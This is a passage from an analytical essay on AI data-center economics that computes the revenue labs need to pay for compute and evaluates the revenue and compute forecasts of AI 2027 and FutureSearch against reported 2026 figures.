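All of these estimates are versions of one calculation. Suppose a cluster costs *K* dollars, lasts *n* years, and has to earn its owner a yearly return of *r*. A payment of *A* dollars received after *t* years is worth *A* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. Adding up *n* equal yearly payments and setting the total equal to *K* gives the yearly capital cost:

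*A* = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

The cluster also costs *O* dollars a year to run. If compute takes a share *m* of the lab's revenue, the revenue needed each year is

*R* = (*A* + *O*) / *m*

This *m* is compute spending divided by revenue, the multiple from the first section. The rest of the revenue goes to staff, other costs and profit.

If everything in a $100 billion cluster lasts five years and the owner earns a 10% return, the capital cost is $26.4 billion a year. Of that, $20 billion replaces the equipment and the rest is the owner's return. But buildings and power systems last much longer than chips. If the buildings and power systems make up 40% of the cost and last 15 years, they cost $5.3 billion a year and the chips cost $15.8 billion, for a total of $21.1 billion a year.

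Epoch AI's figures for a typical data center imply running costs of about $2.4 billion a year for a cluster of this price. With those included, the lab has to pay $23.5 billion a year. If the lab spends 60% of its revenue on compute, close to Anthropic's share in the third quarter of 2026, it needs $39 billion of revenue a year.

### Which input matters most

The table starts from that $39 billion and changes one input at a time.

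| Input | Starting value | Revenue needed if the input halves | Revenue needed if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of revenue | 60% | $78 billion | $20 billion |
| Life of the chips | 5 years | $60 billion | $29 billion |
| Rate of return | 10% | $33 billion | $52 billion |
| Running costs | $2.4 billion a year | $37 billion | $43 billion |

The share of revenue spent on compute matters most, because the cluster's whole bill is divided by it. That share is also unstable. Anthropic's compute spending was 1.5 times its revenue in late 2025 and 0.48 times two quarters later, so the same cluster would require $16 billion of revenue at the first ratio and $49 billion at the second. Revenue of $16 billion is enough only while investors cover the rest of the bill.

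Raising the rate of return from 10% to 12% adds only 6% to the revenue needed, because most of the yearly cost of a short-lived chip goes to replacing it.

Nobody knows how long the current chips will keep earning money. If they last three years, the required revenue rises to $53 billion, and if they last six, it falls to $36 billion. Lenders tend to assume six years, according to a sponsored article in The Information about companies that rent out chips. In the same article, Nick Robbins, an executive at CoreWeave, one of those companies, said that much older Nvidia chips such as the V100 and A100 still earn strong returns. CoreWeave borrows to buy chips, so it benefits when lenders believe this. In 2024, by contrast, Cahn expected each new generation of chips to be so much better that the previous one would lose value faster than buyers realized.

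Cahn's concern applies even if a chip keeps working for five years, because the formula assumes that it earns the same amount every year. If rents instead fall in line with the 30% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, each year's rent is 23% lower than the last. To earn the same 10% return, the chips in the example would then have to bring in $23.8 billion in their first year instead of $15.8 billion, and would bring in only $8.3 billion in their fifth. The lab would need $52 billion of revenue in the first year, about as much as if the chips lasted three years. The rise in rents in early 2026 supports Robbins, but old chips had little competition from new ones during that shortage.

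### The three estimates under the same assumptions

Cahn's rule agrees closely with the formula. He asks for $200 billion of lifetime revenue from a $100 billion data center, and the example gives $195 billion over five years. He leaves out the owner's return but allows only half of revenue for compute instead of 60%, and the two differences nearly cancel.

Bain's analysts expect companies to spend $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion on new data centers by 2030, and they estimate that this investment needs $6 trillion of revenue a year. With the inputs from the example, the formula gives $2.0 trillion to $2.5 trillion. It would give $6 trillion only if compute took 20% to 25% of revenue. That may be true of cloud companies, but AI labs currently spend a much larger share. By the formula, revenue from existing products would fall short by $0.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year, compared with $4.2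 trillion in Bain's estimate.

JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year is about a third of what the formula gives. The formula would give about $620 billion if the chips never wore out and all revenue went to compute, with $500 billion for a 10% return on $5 trillion and about $120 billion for running costs at Epoch AI's rate. The bank may have counted replacement chips as a separate cost. If it didn't, its figure is much too low.

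Consumers alone couldn't provide $2 trillion a year. The bond manager PIMCO calculated that 4.9 billion users paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. At that price, $2 trillion would take 8.3 billion subscribers, which is more than the world's population, so businesses would have to pay for much of it.

The amount of spending is also uncertain, because it depends on what analysts count. In November 2026 Gartner, a firm that sells research on technology markets, forecast $2.4 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2027, up 53% from 2026. That implies nearly $1.6 trillion of spending in 2026, about twice the $780 billion that Bain expects from the five largest American spenders. Servers designed for AI account for only $528 billion of Gartner's 2026 total. A forecaster who starts from Gartner's figure will conclude that AI has to earn about twice as much as one who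 starts from Bain's.

Forecasters can also use the formula to estimate the largest cluster a lab can afford. In the example, the cluster costs 2.6 times the lab's annual revenue, well above the multiples of 0.2 to 1.0 that Aschenbrenner's figures implied. But this calculation assumes the cluster is the lab's only compute. A lab that already rents other capacity can afford less, which is why investors questioned OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments when it had about $13 billion of revenue.

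### If revenue comes late

Critics of these estimates often reply that new infrastructure takes years to pay off. Railways lost money before towns and farms grew up along them. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) makes a similar case using the "productivity J-curve", an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Companies adopting a major new technology first spend time and money retraining staff and reorganizing work, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. The article forecasts nearly $4 trillion of AI capital expenditure and just under $2 trillion of revenue by 2030, with revenue overtaking spending in about 2032.

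Cahn accepted the comparison with railways but pointed out that chips lose their value much sooner. Under the formula, a railway that lasts 40 years and earns nothing for the first two has to earn 22% more in each later year to give the same 10% return. Chips that last five years and also earn nothing for the first two would have to earn 84% more in each of the remaining three. For the whole $100 billion cluster, the yearly revenue needed rises from $39 billion to $64 billion, not counting running costs during the idle years.

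Companies can avoid some of this loss by putting up buildings first and buying chips only once they have customers. Few of their chips are idle at the moment, because the labs are short of compute. A delay is most dangerous for a company that has borrowed to buy chips and has no tenant for them.

An estimate can also look worse than it is when some of the revenue arrives after the period it covers. Gartner (2026) calculated that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion. But chips installed at the start of 2029 will have earned only two of their five years' income by the end of 2030, and the buildings around them will have more than a decade of use left. Some of the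 missing $4.9 trillion may therefore arrive after 2030.

### If other businesses can pay

Large technology companies can build data centers with money from advertising and ordinary cloud services, as they did from 2024 to 2026. According to JPMorgan, in late 2025 the largest cloud companies were putting $500 billion of their $700 billion in yearly operating income into capital expenditure. Gartner also thinks these companies are big enough to absorb losses on AI, but it expects more than 80% of the smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to lose their independence.

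Other income helps a company survive a bad investment, but it doesn't make the investment profitable. Shareholders could have received the money as dividends or had it invested elsewhere. S&P Global (2026) found that in past investment booms, spending turned down once the return on the next project no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. Companies also have less spare cash now. Across the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the ratio of cash to capital expenditure reached 3.3 in 2021 and has fallen since, partly because companies are paying for AI.

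The objection is stronger when AI improves a company's older products. If AI helps Meta choose better advertisements, the extra income counts as advertising revenue, so a forecaster who looks only at AI sales will miss it. Goldman Sachs estimated the income that AI would bring to owners of capital across the whole American economy. Fortune (2025) reported the estimate as $8 trillion in present value, within a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The $8 trillion figure is more than the $5.5 trillion JPMorgan expects companies to spend worldwide. But much of this income would go to companies that use AI, and data center owners would receive only what those companies pay for computing.

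### If research pays off later

A lab also uses its compute to develop future models, so current revenue may be the wrong test. Suppose half of the $100 billion cluster serves customers and half does research. The serving half has to earn $19.5 billion of revenue a year. The research half has to earn the same amount, but that revenue can come from a later model.

That model has to earn more if its revenue might come late or if it might fail. If the revenue comes two years late, a 10% return requires $23.7 billion a year instead of $19.5 billion. If only half of such projects succeed, each success has to bring in $47 billion a year. The later model must earn this on top of the cost of serving its own customers. And if competitors soon catch up, the lab has to keep paying for research just to hold its position.

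Anthropic's experience supports betting on later models. Its sales in late 2025 didn't justify its compute spending, but its run rate then grew ninefold in ten months, which made the same spending look small. OpenAI made a similar bet in 2026, but its run rate was flat that autumn.

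## AI 2027's compute forecast: a growing share of the world's chips

Bain and JPMorgan started from planned spending and worked out the revenue it would need. Forecasters can also estimate how many AI chips factories will make and what share of them one lab will use. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) relies on an estimate of this kind for its scenario, in which OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever real lab is ahead, automates AI research during 2027.

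Dean (2025), a co-author of AI 2027, projected in a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, that the compute of the scenario's leading lab, OpenBrain, would grow about 40-fold in the three years to December 2027, to between 15 and 20 million H100-equivalents. He expected its yearly revenue to grow 35-fold, from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. He made the two projections almost separately, deriving compute from chip supply and revenue from OpenAI's past sales.

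### From chip factories to one lab

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He got this rate by multiplying yearly growth in chip efficiency (1.35 times) by yearly growth in chip production (1.65 times).

The efficiency figure extends a historical trend from Epoch AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected the Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 and 2.4 times as large, or 2.5 times the performance per unit of chip area. Over three years, that is growth of about 1.35 times a year.

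The production figure depends on advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected capacity for both to double every year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of the packaging, had announced plans to multiply its capacity by only 1.6 a year. Dividing that by 1.2 gives production growth of 1.33 times a year, which would bring the world's stock to about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 instead of 100 million.

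To estimate the leading lab's share, Dean began with a report that OpenAI expected to pay $5.4 billion for computing in 2024. He took this to mean that it rented 250,000 H100s on average over the year and 460,000 by the end, about 5% of the world's stock. He projected that the share would reach 15% to 20% by the end of 2027, growing about 1.5 times a year. The lab's compute would therefore grow by

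2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year.

A lab's share of the world's chips can grow only if other users' shares shrink. Dean expected several labs to gain share, with Anthropic going from 4% to 11% and xAI from 2% to 12%. Google would move most of its chips from its other products to developing frontier models, raising the share of the world's chips it uses for that purpose from 6% to 16%. Smaller American users would drop from 23% to 11%, and users outside the United States and China from 18% to 11%. If those users had kept their shares and OpenAI's had stayed at 5%, OpenAI would have ended 2027 with 5 million H100-equivalents.

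### Costs and revenue

Spending grows more slowly than compute because computing gets cheaper. Dean estimated that a dollar would buy about 1.4 times as much computing each year, so compute growth of 3.4 times a year requires spending to grow about 2.4 times a year. For revenue, he started with OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and roughly $4 billion in 2024, and projected slowing growth from there. He still expected growth to stay high because customers would pay a lot for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

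The table gives his projections in billions of dollars. The last column divides compute spending by revenue.

| Year | Revenue | Revenue growth | Compute cost | Cost growth | Cost / revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | – | 1.8 | – | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4.0× | 6 | 3.3× | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 14 | 3.5× | 16 | 2.7× | 1.1 |
| 2026 | 45 | 3.2× | 40 | 2.5× | 0.9 |
| 2027 | 140 | 3.1× | 100 | 2.5× | 0.7 |

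The lab goes from a $2 billion shortfall in 2024, before paying any staff, to having $40 billion left after paying for compute in 2027. This happens because Dean projected revenue and costs separately, and his projected revenue grows faster than his projected costs every year.

His breakdown of the lab's chip use helps show what would have to change. He assigned 33% of its compute to serving customers in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 28% in 2026, and his quarterly figures for 2027 average about 17%. Applying those percentages to the costs above gives the following multiples of revenue.

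| Year | Serving customers | Research, training and other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2025 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 2026 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2027 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The cost of serving customers falls from half of revenue in 2024 to an eighth in 2027. By Dean's figures, each H100-equivalent that serves customers brings in about $40,000 in 2026 and $78,000 in 2027. Customers would have to pay almost twice as much for the same amount of computing in 2027 as in 2026, even as it became cheaper to provide.

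They might do so if agents could replace skilled workers, but only if no competitor sold similar agents for less. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. In a review a year later, the group behind the scenario put the gap between the top American labs at zero to two months (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). With a gap that small, competitors could force prices down.

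### Figures that disagree

Dean gave more than one figure for several of these quantities. His summary puts growth in both revenue and costs at about 3 times a year. His financial section puts cost growth at 2.4, but the costs in its table grow 2.55 times a year from 2024 to 2027. That section also divides 3.4 by 1.5 instead of 1.4, which would give 2.3, not 2.4. A footnote explains that 1.5 is the recent rate at which computing gets cheaper. He expected competition for chips to reduce that rate to 1.2 in 2027, for an average of 1.4.

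He also wrote that OpenAI's compute spending had grown 11- to 22-fold a year from 2022 to 2024. According to his inputs, that was the total increase over the two years, so spending grew 3.3- to 4.6-fold a year.

The largest discrepancy is between the financial table and Dean's table of how the lab would use its compute. The latter puts compute spending at $5.4 billion in 2024, $12.5 billion in 2025, $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027. Dividing those figures by the same revenue gives multiples of 1.35, 0.89, 0.67 and 0.86, so the multiple rises in 2027 instead of continuing to fall.

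The usage table also implies that an H100-equivalent costs $7,500 a year in 2026 and $11,200 in 2027, although Dean expected computing to keep getting cheaper. He called his usage section a best guess and the financial one an informed forecast, so the financial table is probably the better guide to his view. Still, the supplement contains support both for and against revenue catching up with compute spending in 2027.

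OpenBrain's run rate is also too low for its yearly revenue. In the scenario, it is about $55 billion at the end of 2026. For OpenBrain to book $140 billion in 2027, its run rate would have to grow about fivefold during the year, whereas yearly revenue in the table grows 3.1 times. A real lab could therefore be ahead of the scenario on run rate and behind it on revenue for the year.

### Where revenue affects the compute forecast

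Dean's formula for compute does not use revenue as an input. If OpenAI had earned $2 billion in 2024 instead of $4 billion, his method could have projected the same number of chips, and only the comparison of revenue with costs would have looked worse. He uses revenue mostly to check whether the lab could afford the compute he projected.

He did use revenue to justify the rising shares, but he relied on judgment rather than a formula. He expected Microsoft and Amazon to build quickly because OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from them, would be earning tens of billions of dollars a year. He lowered Meta's share of the world's chips from 12% to 9% because he thought its mostly open-source models would earn too little to justify building as fast. He also put Anthropic slightly behind OpenAI in 2024, partly because its lower revenue gave it less access to capital. Since he gave no rule for converting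 revenue into a share of chips, another forecaster can't recalculate the shares when revenue turns out higher or lower.

Revenue matters most directly to his prediction that the leading lab would start building its own data centers in late 2026. He considered this consistent with a run rate of $50 billion by the end of that year. The lab would spend about $90 billion to acquire 6% of the world's compute, or 6 million H100-equivalents at $15,000 each.

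That purchase costs 1.8 times the revenue run rate supporting it. Under the formula in the previous section, a lab could have a cluster costing 2.6 times its revenue, but only if it had no other compute to pay for. But OpenBrain would also be paying to rent more than twice as many chips as it owned.

A lab that owns its chips also pays for them earlier. Dean assumed that chips last about four years, so data centers worth $90 billion would cost roughly $23 billion a year, spread over that time. If his $100 billion of compute costs for 2027 includes only that $23 billion, and the lab pays for all the data centers that year, it would pay out about $168 billion for compute. That is $28 billion more than its revenue, so the lab would still need outside money even in the year its multiple fell to 0.7.

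### A trend from two years of revenue

Readers debated the revenue projection online soon after Dean published it. One defended it by saying that AI companies had tripled their revenue every year for the previous few years. Another objected that Dean had only two figures, OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024, and that anyone can draw a straight line through two points. A defender conceded that the data covered only about two years but said that Epoch AI had several figures for each year. The defender also cited a breakdown by the forecasting company FutureSearch of how a lab could earn $100 billion, and thought such revenue plausible even without extrapolation if AI improved as quickly as in the scenario.

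The objection is correct about Dean's calculation. Two yearly totals give only one growth factor, 4, so they can't show whether growth is slowing. Dean chose the later factors of 3.5, 3.2 and 3.1 himself. His forecast for 2027 would have been $256 billion if he had kept the factor at 4, and $60 billion if he had chosen 3, 2.5 and 2.

Run rates would have suggested slower growth. OpenAI's rose from $2 billion to between $5 billion and $6 billion during 2024, a factor of 2.5 to 3. Two more years of growth at those rates would give $31 billion to $54 billion at the end of 2026. Dean's $50 billion is near the top of that range, so run rates would have supported his 2026 forecast only if growth didn't slow.

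### Could a lab finance the growth?

Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, argued that the revenue forecast was implausible and that even $140 billion wouldn't pay for the research in the scenario. OpenAI expected to reach about $125 billion only in 2029. From OpenAI's 2024 budget, Randaly estimated that serving customers and related costs took 75% of revenue and Microsoft's revenue share took another 20%, which would leave $7 billion of $140 billion. Randaly projected a research budget of $70 billion for 2027 by multiplying OpenAI's $4 billion in 2024 by 2.6 each year.

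Investors would have to cover the difference, and Randaly doubted that they would. The same projection reaches $183 billion in 2028, more than the $155 billion that venture capital firms worldwide put into business software in 2024.

Dean replied to Randaly that $140 billion was what he expected if AI improved as fast as it did in the scenario, not a median forecast, and that it might even be too low in that case. He also objected to the comparison with OpenAI's own forecast, because OpenBrain's revenue was meant to be roughly the highest of any leading lab's. Randaly answered that large companies often take longer to complete a software purchase than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months, so even a much better product might take too long to turn into sales.

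Randaly put OpenAI's 2024 inference costs at $2 billion, half of its revenue, and Dean's figures imply the same. The forecasts differ for later years, when Dean's figures have that share falling to an eighth. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that better training can halve the cost of running a model, so current costs are a poor guide to later ones. Randaly accepted this for a future in which AI progress slows.

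Costs have since moved toward what Dean expected. In the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's whole compute bill, including research, was 48% to 58% of its revenue, so serving customers almost certainly took less than half. Investors have also provided more money than Randaly expected. The $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026 is about 40% of the venture capital total Randaly used for comparison. But Anthropic raised it after its revenue had grown fivefold in about five months, so it doesn't show that investors would fund research on that scale without such growth.

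### How the authors graded their forecast

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It put OpenAI's run rate at about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than in the scenario, which had a lab worth that much in June.

The group scored each prediction by pace, where 100% means events moved as fast as in the scenario. Overall progress scored about 65%, partly because AI had sped up research less than predicted. Growth in compute was mostly on pace, but the group was very unsure about the size of the largest training runs.

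OpenAI's result looks slightly worse if we use full-year revenue. Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* (2026) reports that an internal document put 2025 revenue at $13 billion, compared with $14 billion in Dean's table. The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect, because the scenario's run rates are too low for its yearly totals.

Critics later cited a score of 80% for revenue. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explained in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that this was the average of the scores for revenue and valuation. Valuation had scored 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%. He and Kokotajlo added that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February. Valuations had also caught up and were close to the $1 trillion predicted for April 2026.

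A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked what run rates the authors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach by the end of 2026. The reply was that they had thought about it but had no confident answer.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began using revenue to forecast AI progress itself. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relates the leading lab's revenue run rate to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. In this version, slower data center construction also slows revenue growth, because it slows AI progress. Dean's 2025 table did not include this connection.

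Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow soon, so they used a current rate of 5x to 7x a year instead of 10x. Even the low end of that range was too high for the following months. At 5x a year, Anthropic's run rate would have grown from $65 billion at the end of July to $97 billion by the end of October, but it reached only $81 billion.

### The 2026 forecast in December

The run rate of the leading lab, Anthropic, passed the scenario's 2026 figure of $55 billion by the end of July, at least five months early. Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales inflates its run rate, but probably not enough to change the result. Subtracting the cloud partners' share would bring the October run rate below $55 billion only if that share were more than 32%.

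Anthropic will also very probably pass the $45 billion that Dean forecast for the year. It took in about $29 billion in the second and third quarters, so another quarter like the third would be enough even without counting the first. OpenAI will probably fall short of that figure. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, and its run rate was much lower early in the year.

The forecast succeeds because OpenBrain stands for whichever lab is ahead. Dean started from OpenAI's revenue, but his table would have been too high for 2026 as a forecast of OpenAI's revenue alone. Taking the highest of several labs also makes a forecast of fast growth easier to meet, because only one of them has to grow that quickly.

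Dean's forecast was still much closer than the labs' own plans. OpenAI expected $30 billion of revenue in 2026, according to Understanding AI. Muppidi reported that Anthropic, early in the year, expected at most $18 billion. In December 2025, Anthropic had projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026. It had almost reached that by April, according to Muppidi's *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year*.

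Dean was wrong, however, to assume that growth would slow a little each year. You and Bye found that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, then at a pace of 7.5 times a year until August 2026. Growth slowed sharply only in the autumn.

The 2027 forecast depends on how fast AI improves, and by one measure AI is improving faster than in the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Revenue may not need to grow as fast as it did in early 2026 to reach Dean's $140 billion. If Anthropic's run rate keeps growing at its pace from August to October, the company will book about $150 billion in 2027.

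His forecast of compute spending fits both labs less well. The table puts the leading lab's compute spending at 0.9 times its revenue in 2026. Anthropic spent 0.58 times its revenue on compute in the third quarter, while the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend will probably be more than 1.2 times its revenue for the year. OpenAI may therefore spend more on compute than Anthropic despite having less revenue.

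## FutureSearch's forecasts: which products could bring in 100 billion dollars

Dean supported his revenue projection for OpenBrain with work by FutureSearch, which helped write parts of AI 2027. FutureSearch broke revenue down by product and estimated how many customers would buy each one and at what price. With this kind of forecast, readers can see which products have to succeed and dispute each one separately.

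FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* describes how OpenAI could reach a run rate of about $100 billion by June 2027. In May 2025, FutureSearch published a median forecast of $39 billion for the same date. The higher figure assumes that AI improves as quickly as in AI 2027, while the lower one accounts for every outcome FutureSearch thought possible.

### Agents as two-thirds of revenue

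The table gives the $100 billion scenario in billions of dollars of run rate.

| Product | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | 3.8 | 14.5 | 3.8× |
| Business software | 2.3 | 17.4 | 7.6× |
| Agents | 0.5 | 62.6 | 125× |
| Total | 6.6 | 94.5 | 14.3× |

FutureSearch elsewhere gives the total as $99 billion, which is $4.5 billion more than the table's total. The difference may be revenue from OpenAI's API, which lets developers pay to use its models in their own software. The table leaves out API revenue, for which FutureSearch's median forecast is $5 billion.

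The total grows about 3.3 times a year, only slightly faster than the near-tripling that FutureSearch saw in early 2025. A forecaster could therefore have reached a similar total by extending the trend, without noticing that it depends on agents. Without them, the scenario produces just $32 billion.

FutureSearch expected five kinds of agent: assistants that handle schedules and messages, customer service representatives, knowledge workers such as analysts, software engineers, and researchers. An assistant would still need a person to supervise it. OpenAI could charge much more for the other four because they would replace workers.

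FutureSearch cited prices from $200 a month, for the existing ChatGPT Pro subscription, to the $20,000 a month OpenAI had discussed charging for research agents. The next table shows, for each price, how many agents OpenAI would have to sell to bring in the whole $62.6 billion at that price alone.

| Kind of agent | Price per month | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $200 | 26 million |
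| Low-end replacement worker | $2,000 | 2.6 million |
| Software engineer | $10,000 | 520,000 |
| Researcher | $20,000 | 260,000 |

OpenAI had at least 125,000 Pro subscribers in early 2025. To match the scenario at $200 a month, it would have needed about 200 times as many, so the scenario depends heavily on agents good enough that customers would pay the equivalent of a salary for them.

### A trend drawn from five winners

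FutureSearch checked whether such fast growth was believable by looking at how long the fastest companies had taken to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. The last column below adds the longest time anyone could have observed by 2025.

| Company | Reached $1 billion | Reached $100 billion | Years taken | Longest observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990 | 2018 | 28 | 35 |
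| Amazon | 1997 | 2015 | 18 | 28 |
| Google | 2003 | 2017 | 14 | 22 |
| Facebook | 2009 | 2021 | 12 (FutureSearch counts 11) | 16 |
| ByteDance | 2017 | 2023 | 6 | 8 |

FutureSearch concluded that the time needed was falling by about 40% per decade. An exponential trend fitted to the five companies gives 4.6 years for a company that, like OpenAI, reached $1 billion in 2023. Dean described a rise in four years as "the fastest ever, but also is on trend".

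Some of that trend comes from how the list was made. A company that reached $1 billion in 2017 could be on the list by 2025 only if it took eight years or less. If another company from that year needs 28 years, as Microsoft did, it won't join until 2045. So the recent entries would look fast even if companies in general were growing no faster than before.

The list also leaves out every company that reached $1 billion but never came near $100 billion, and most companies that reach $1 billion are in that group. It can suggest how long OpenAI would take to reach $100 billion if it succeeded, but not how likely it is to succeed. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, said in Gradient Flow's interview *OpenAI’s $125B Claim* that growing this fast would take monopolistic dominance, which was far from guaranteed.

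Anthropic has grown faster than the trend. Its run rate was $1 billion around the start of 2025 and $81 billion by the end of October 2026. At its autumn pace, it would pass $100 billion early in 2027, about two years after it was at $1 billion. The older companies' figures are for full-year revenue, but Anthropic would probably take about two years on that measure too.

### A median of $39 billion

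*OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), FutureSearch's forecast of what would actually happen, gave a median of $39 billion for OpenAI's total revenue, with an 80% range of $11 billion to $70 billion. For individual products, it gave medians, shown here in billions of dollars beside the $100 billion scenario.

| Product | Median forecast | $100 billion scenario |
|---|---|---|
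| Consumer subscriptions | 15 | 14.5 |
| Business software | 9 | 17.4 |
| API | 5 | – |
| Agents | 3.7 | 62.6 |
| Sum | 33 | 94.5 |

The consumer figure in the median column is FutureSearch's 62 million subscribers multiplied by $20 a month. The column adds up to $6 billion less than the overall median. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because when each product has a small chance of doing extremely well, the median of the total is usually higher than the sum of the medians.

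Consumer revenue is nearly the same in the two forecasts, so almost all of the difference between them comes from agents. In the median forecast, 1.1 million people pay $200 a month for assistants, which brings in $2.6 billion. Early customer service and knowledge-work agents bring in the other $1.1 billion, and OpenAI sells no AI software engineers or researchers.

At the low end of the range, OpenAI competes with Microsoft, keeps losing researchers, and can't meet demand because of a shortage of data centers. Its revenue peaks in 2026 and then slips to $11 billion. At the high end, OpenAI is the first to sell agents that can replace workers in several professions.

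FutureSearch called $100 billion "plausible", but its own range implied a chance well below 10%. If the upper half of the range follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that grow by percentages, the chance of reaching $100 billion is about 2%. The $100 billion scenario showed that AI 2027's revenue could come from identifiable products if AI improved fast enough. FutureSearch's actual forecast for OpenAI's revenue was less than half that amount.

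Schwarz leaned toward the lower end. He expected free chatbots from Google and Meta to draw paying users away from ChatGPT, and called the API market a "race to the bottom" because customers can easily switch. He saw agents as the only credible source of very large revenue.

FutureSearch had some evidence that its method worked fairly well for established products. Its *OpenAI's Financials* checks estimates from June 2024 against an OpenAI email leaked three months later and other disclosures. The figure of 7.7 million ChatGPT Plus subscribers looked about right, and the estimate of roughly $500 million a year from the API was much better than press reports of $1 billion. But FutureSearch had estimated 900,000 subscribers to ChatGPT Teams, a new product for small groups of workers, when the true number was probably about 100,000. That error matters for the $100 billion scenario because two-thirds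 of the revenue in it comes from products that barely existed.

### Does one lab have to win?

Randaly objected that the scenario seemed to give OpenAI a near-monopoly on agents, like the one it had on consumer subscriptions. Companies choose software differently from consumers, and OpenAI had no significant technical lead. Randaly also pointed out that FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, 35% more than the actual 20 million. An error that large in the first few months is a reason to doubt a two-year projection.

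Dean again replied that the forecast is for whichever lab leads. If the leader belonged to a company such as Google, he would count only its AI revenue. Another reply was that the leader wouldn't need a monopoly, because a lead of several months could win it a large share of the market.

This defense works better for the revenue total than for the breakdown by product. FutureSearch started from OpenAI's products and customers, and a different leading company would have a different mix of revenue. Anthropic, for example, depended heavily on API sales, which FutureSearch had dismissed as a major source of growth.

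By autumn 2026 no lab had a monopoly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had very large sales. Randaly was right that OpenAI wouldn't dominate, but the market grew large enough that competition hurt revenue much less than the objection implied.

### What customers were buying in 2026

OpenAI passed FutureSearch's $39 billion median by August 2026, almost a year early, in large part because of its business customers. In November, Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026) reported that businesses already generated most of OpenAI's revenue, sooner than the company had planned.

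FutureSearch's growth rates allow a rough estimate of the split between business and consumer revenue. In the third quarter, OpenAI's run rate grew about 70%, while business revenue doubled and consumer revenue rose 20%. If all three figures describe the run rate, businesses accounted for about $37 billion of the $50 billion. If the business and consumer figures describe recognized revenue, which rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, the split is about even. Either way, businesses were paying at least $25 billion a year, compared with $18 billion in the median forecast for business software, the API and agents combined in mid-2027.

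Consumer growth was closer to the forecast. OpenAI has about 50 million paying subscribers, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*, and is on course for about the 62 million in the median forecast. But subscriber numbers have become a less reliable guide to revenue. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reported that OpenAI expected tens of millions of customers to move from the $20 plan to a cheaper one with advertising. Fifty million subscribers would bring in $12 billion a year at $20 a month, but $4.8 billion at $8.

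Neither breakdown from 2025 included OpenAI's advertising, which reached a run rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from it in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030. FutureSearch is less optimistic, partly because only about 2% of ChatGPT prompts involve something a user could buy. Advertisers now pay as little as $25 for a thousand views, down from $60.

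Coding was the first kind of agent work to bring in large sums. FutureSearch puts Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. Schwarz had noticed in 2025 that engineers preferred Anthropic's Claude, and he saw automated coding as an enormous opportunity. But he thought Anthropic's dependence on its API made it vulnerable to falling prices. The Information later wrote that Anthropic had "for now, defeated the naysayers" who expected AI models to become interchangeable.

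FutureSearch's categories obscured this possibility. A developer can run a coding agent by paying for API usage, and Anthropic also earns money when programmers use its models inside Cursor, a code editor made by another company. Labs count these sales as API revenue, although the customers are paying for an agent's work. FutureSearch was right that agents would drive growth, but it expected labs to sell them mainly as replacements for workers, for a monthly fee. Nobody can check the $62.6 billion figure directly, because neither lab reports agent revenue in that form.

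### From $39 billion to $95 billion

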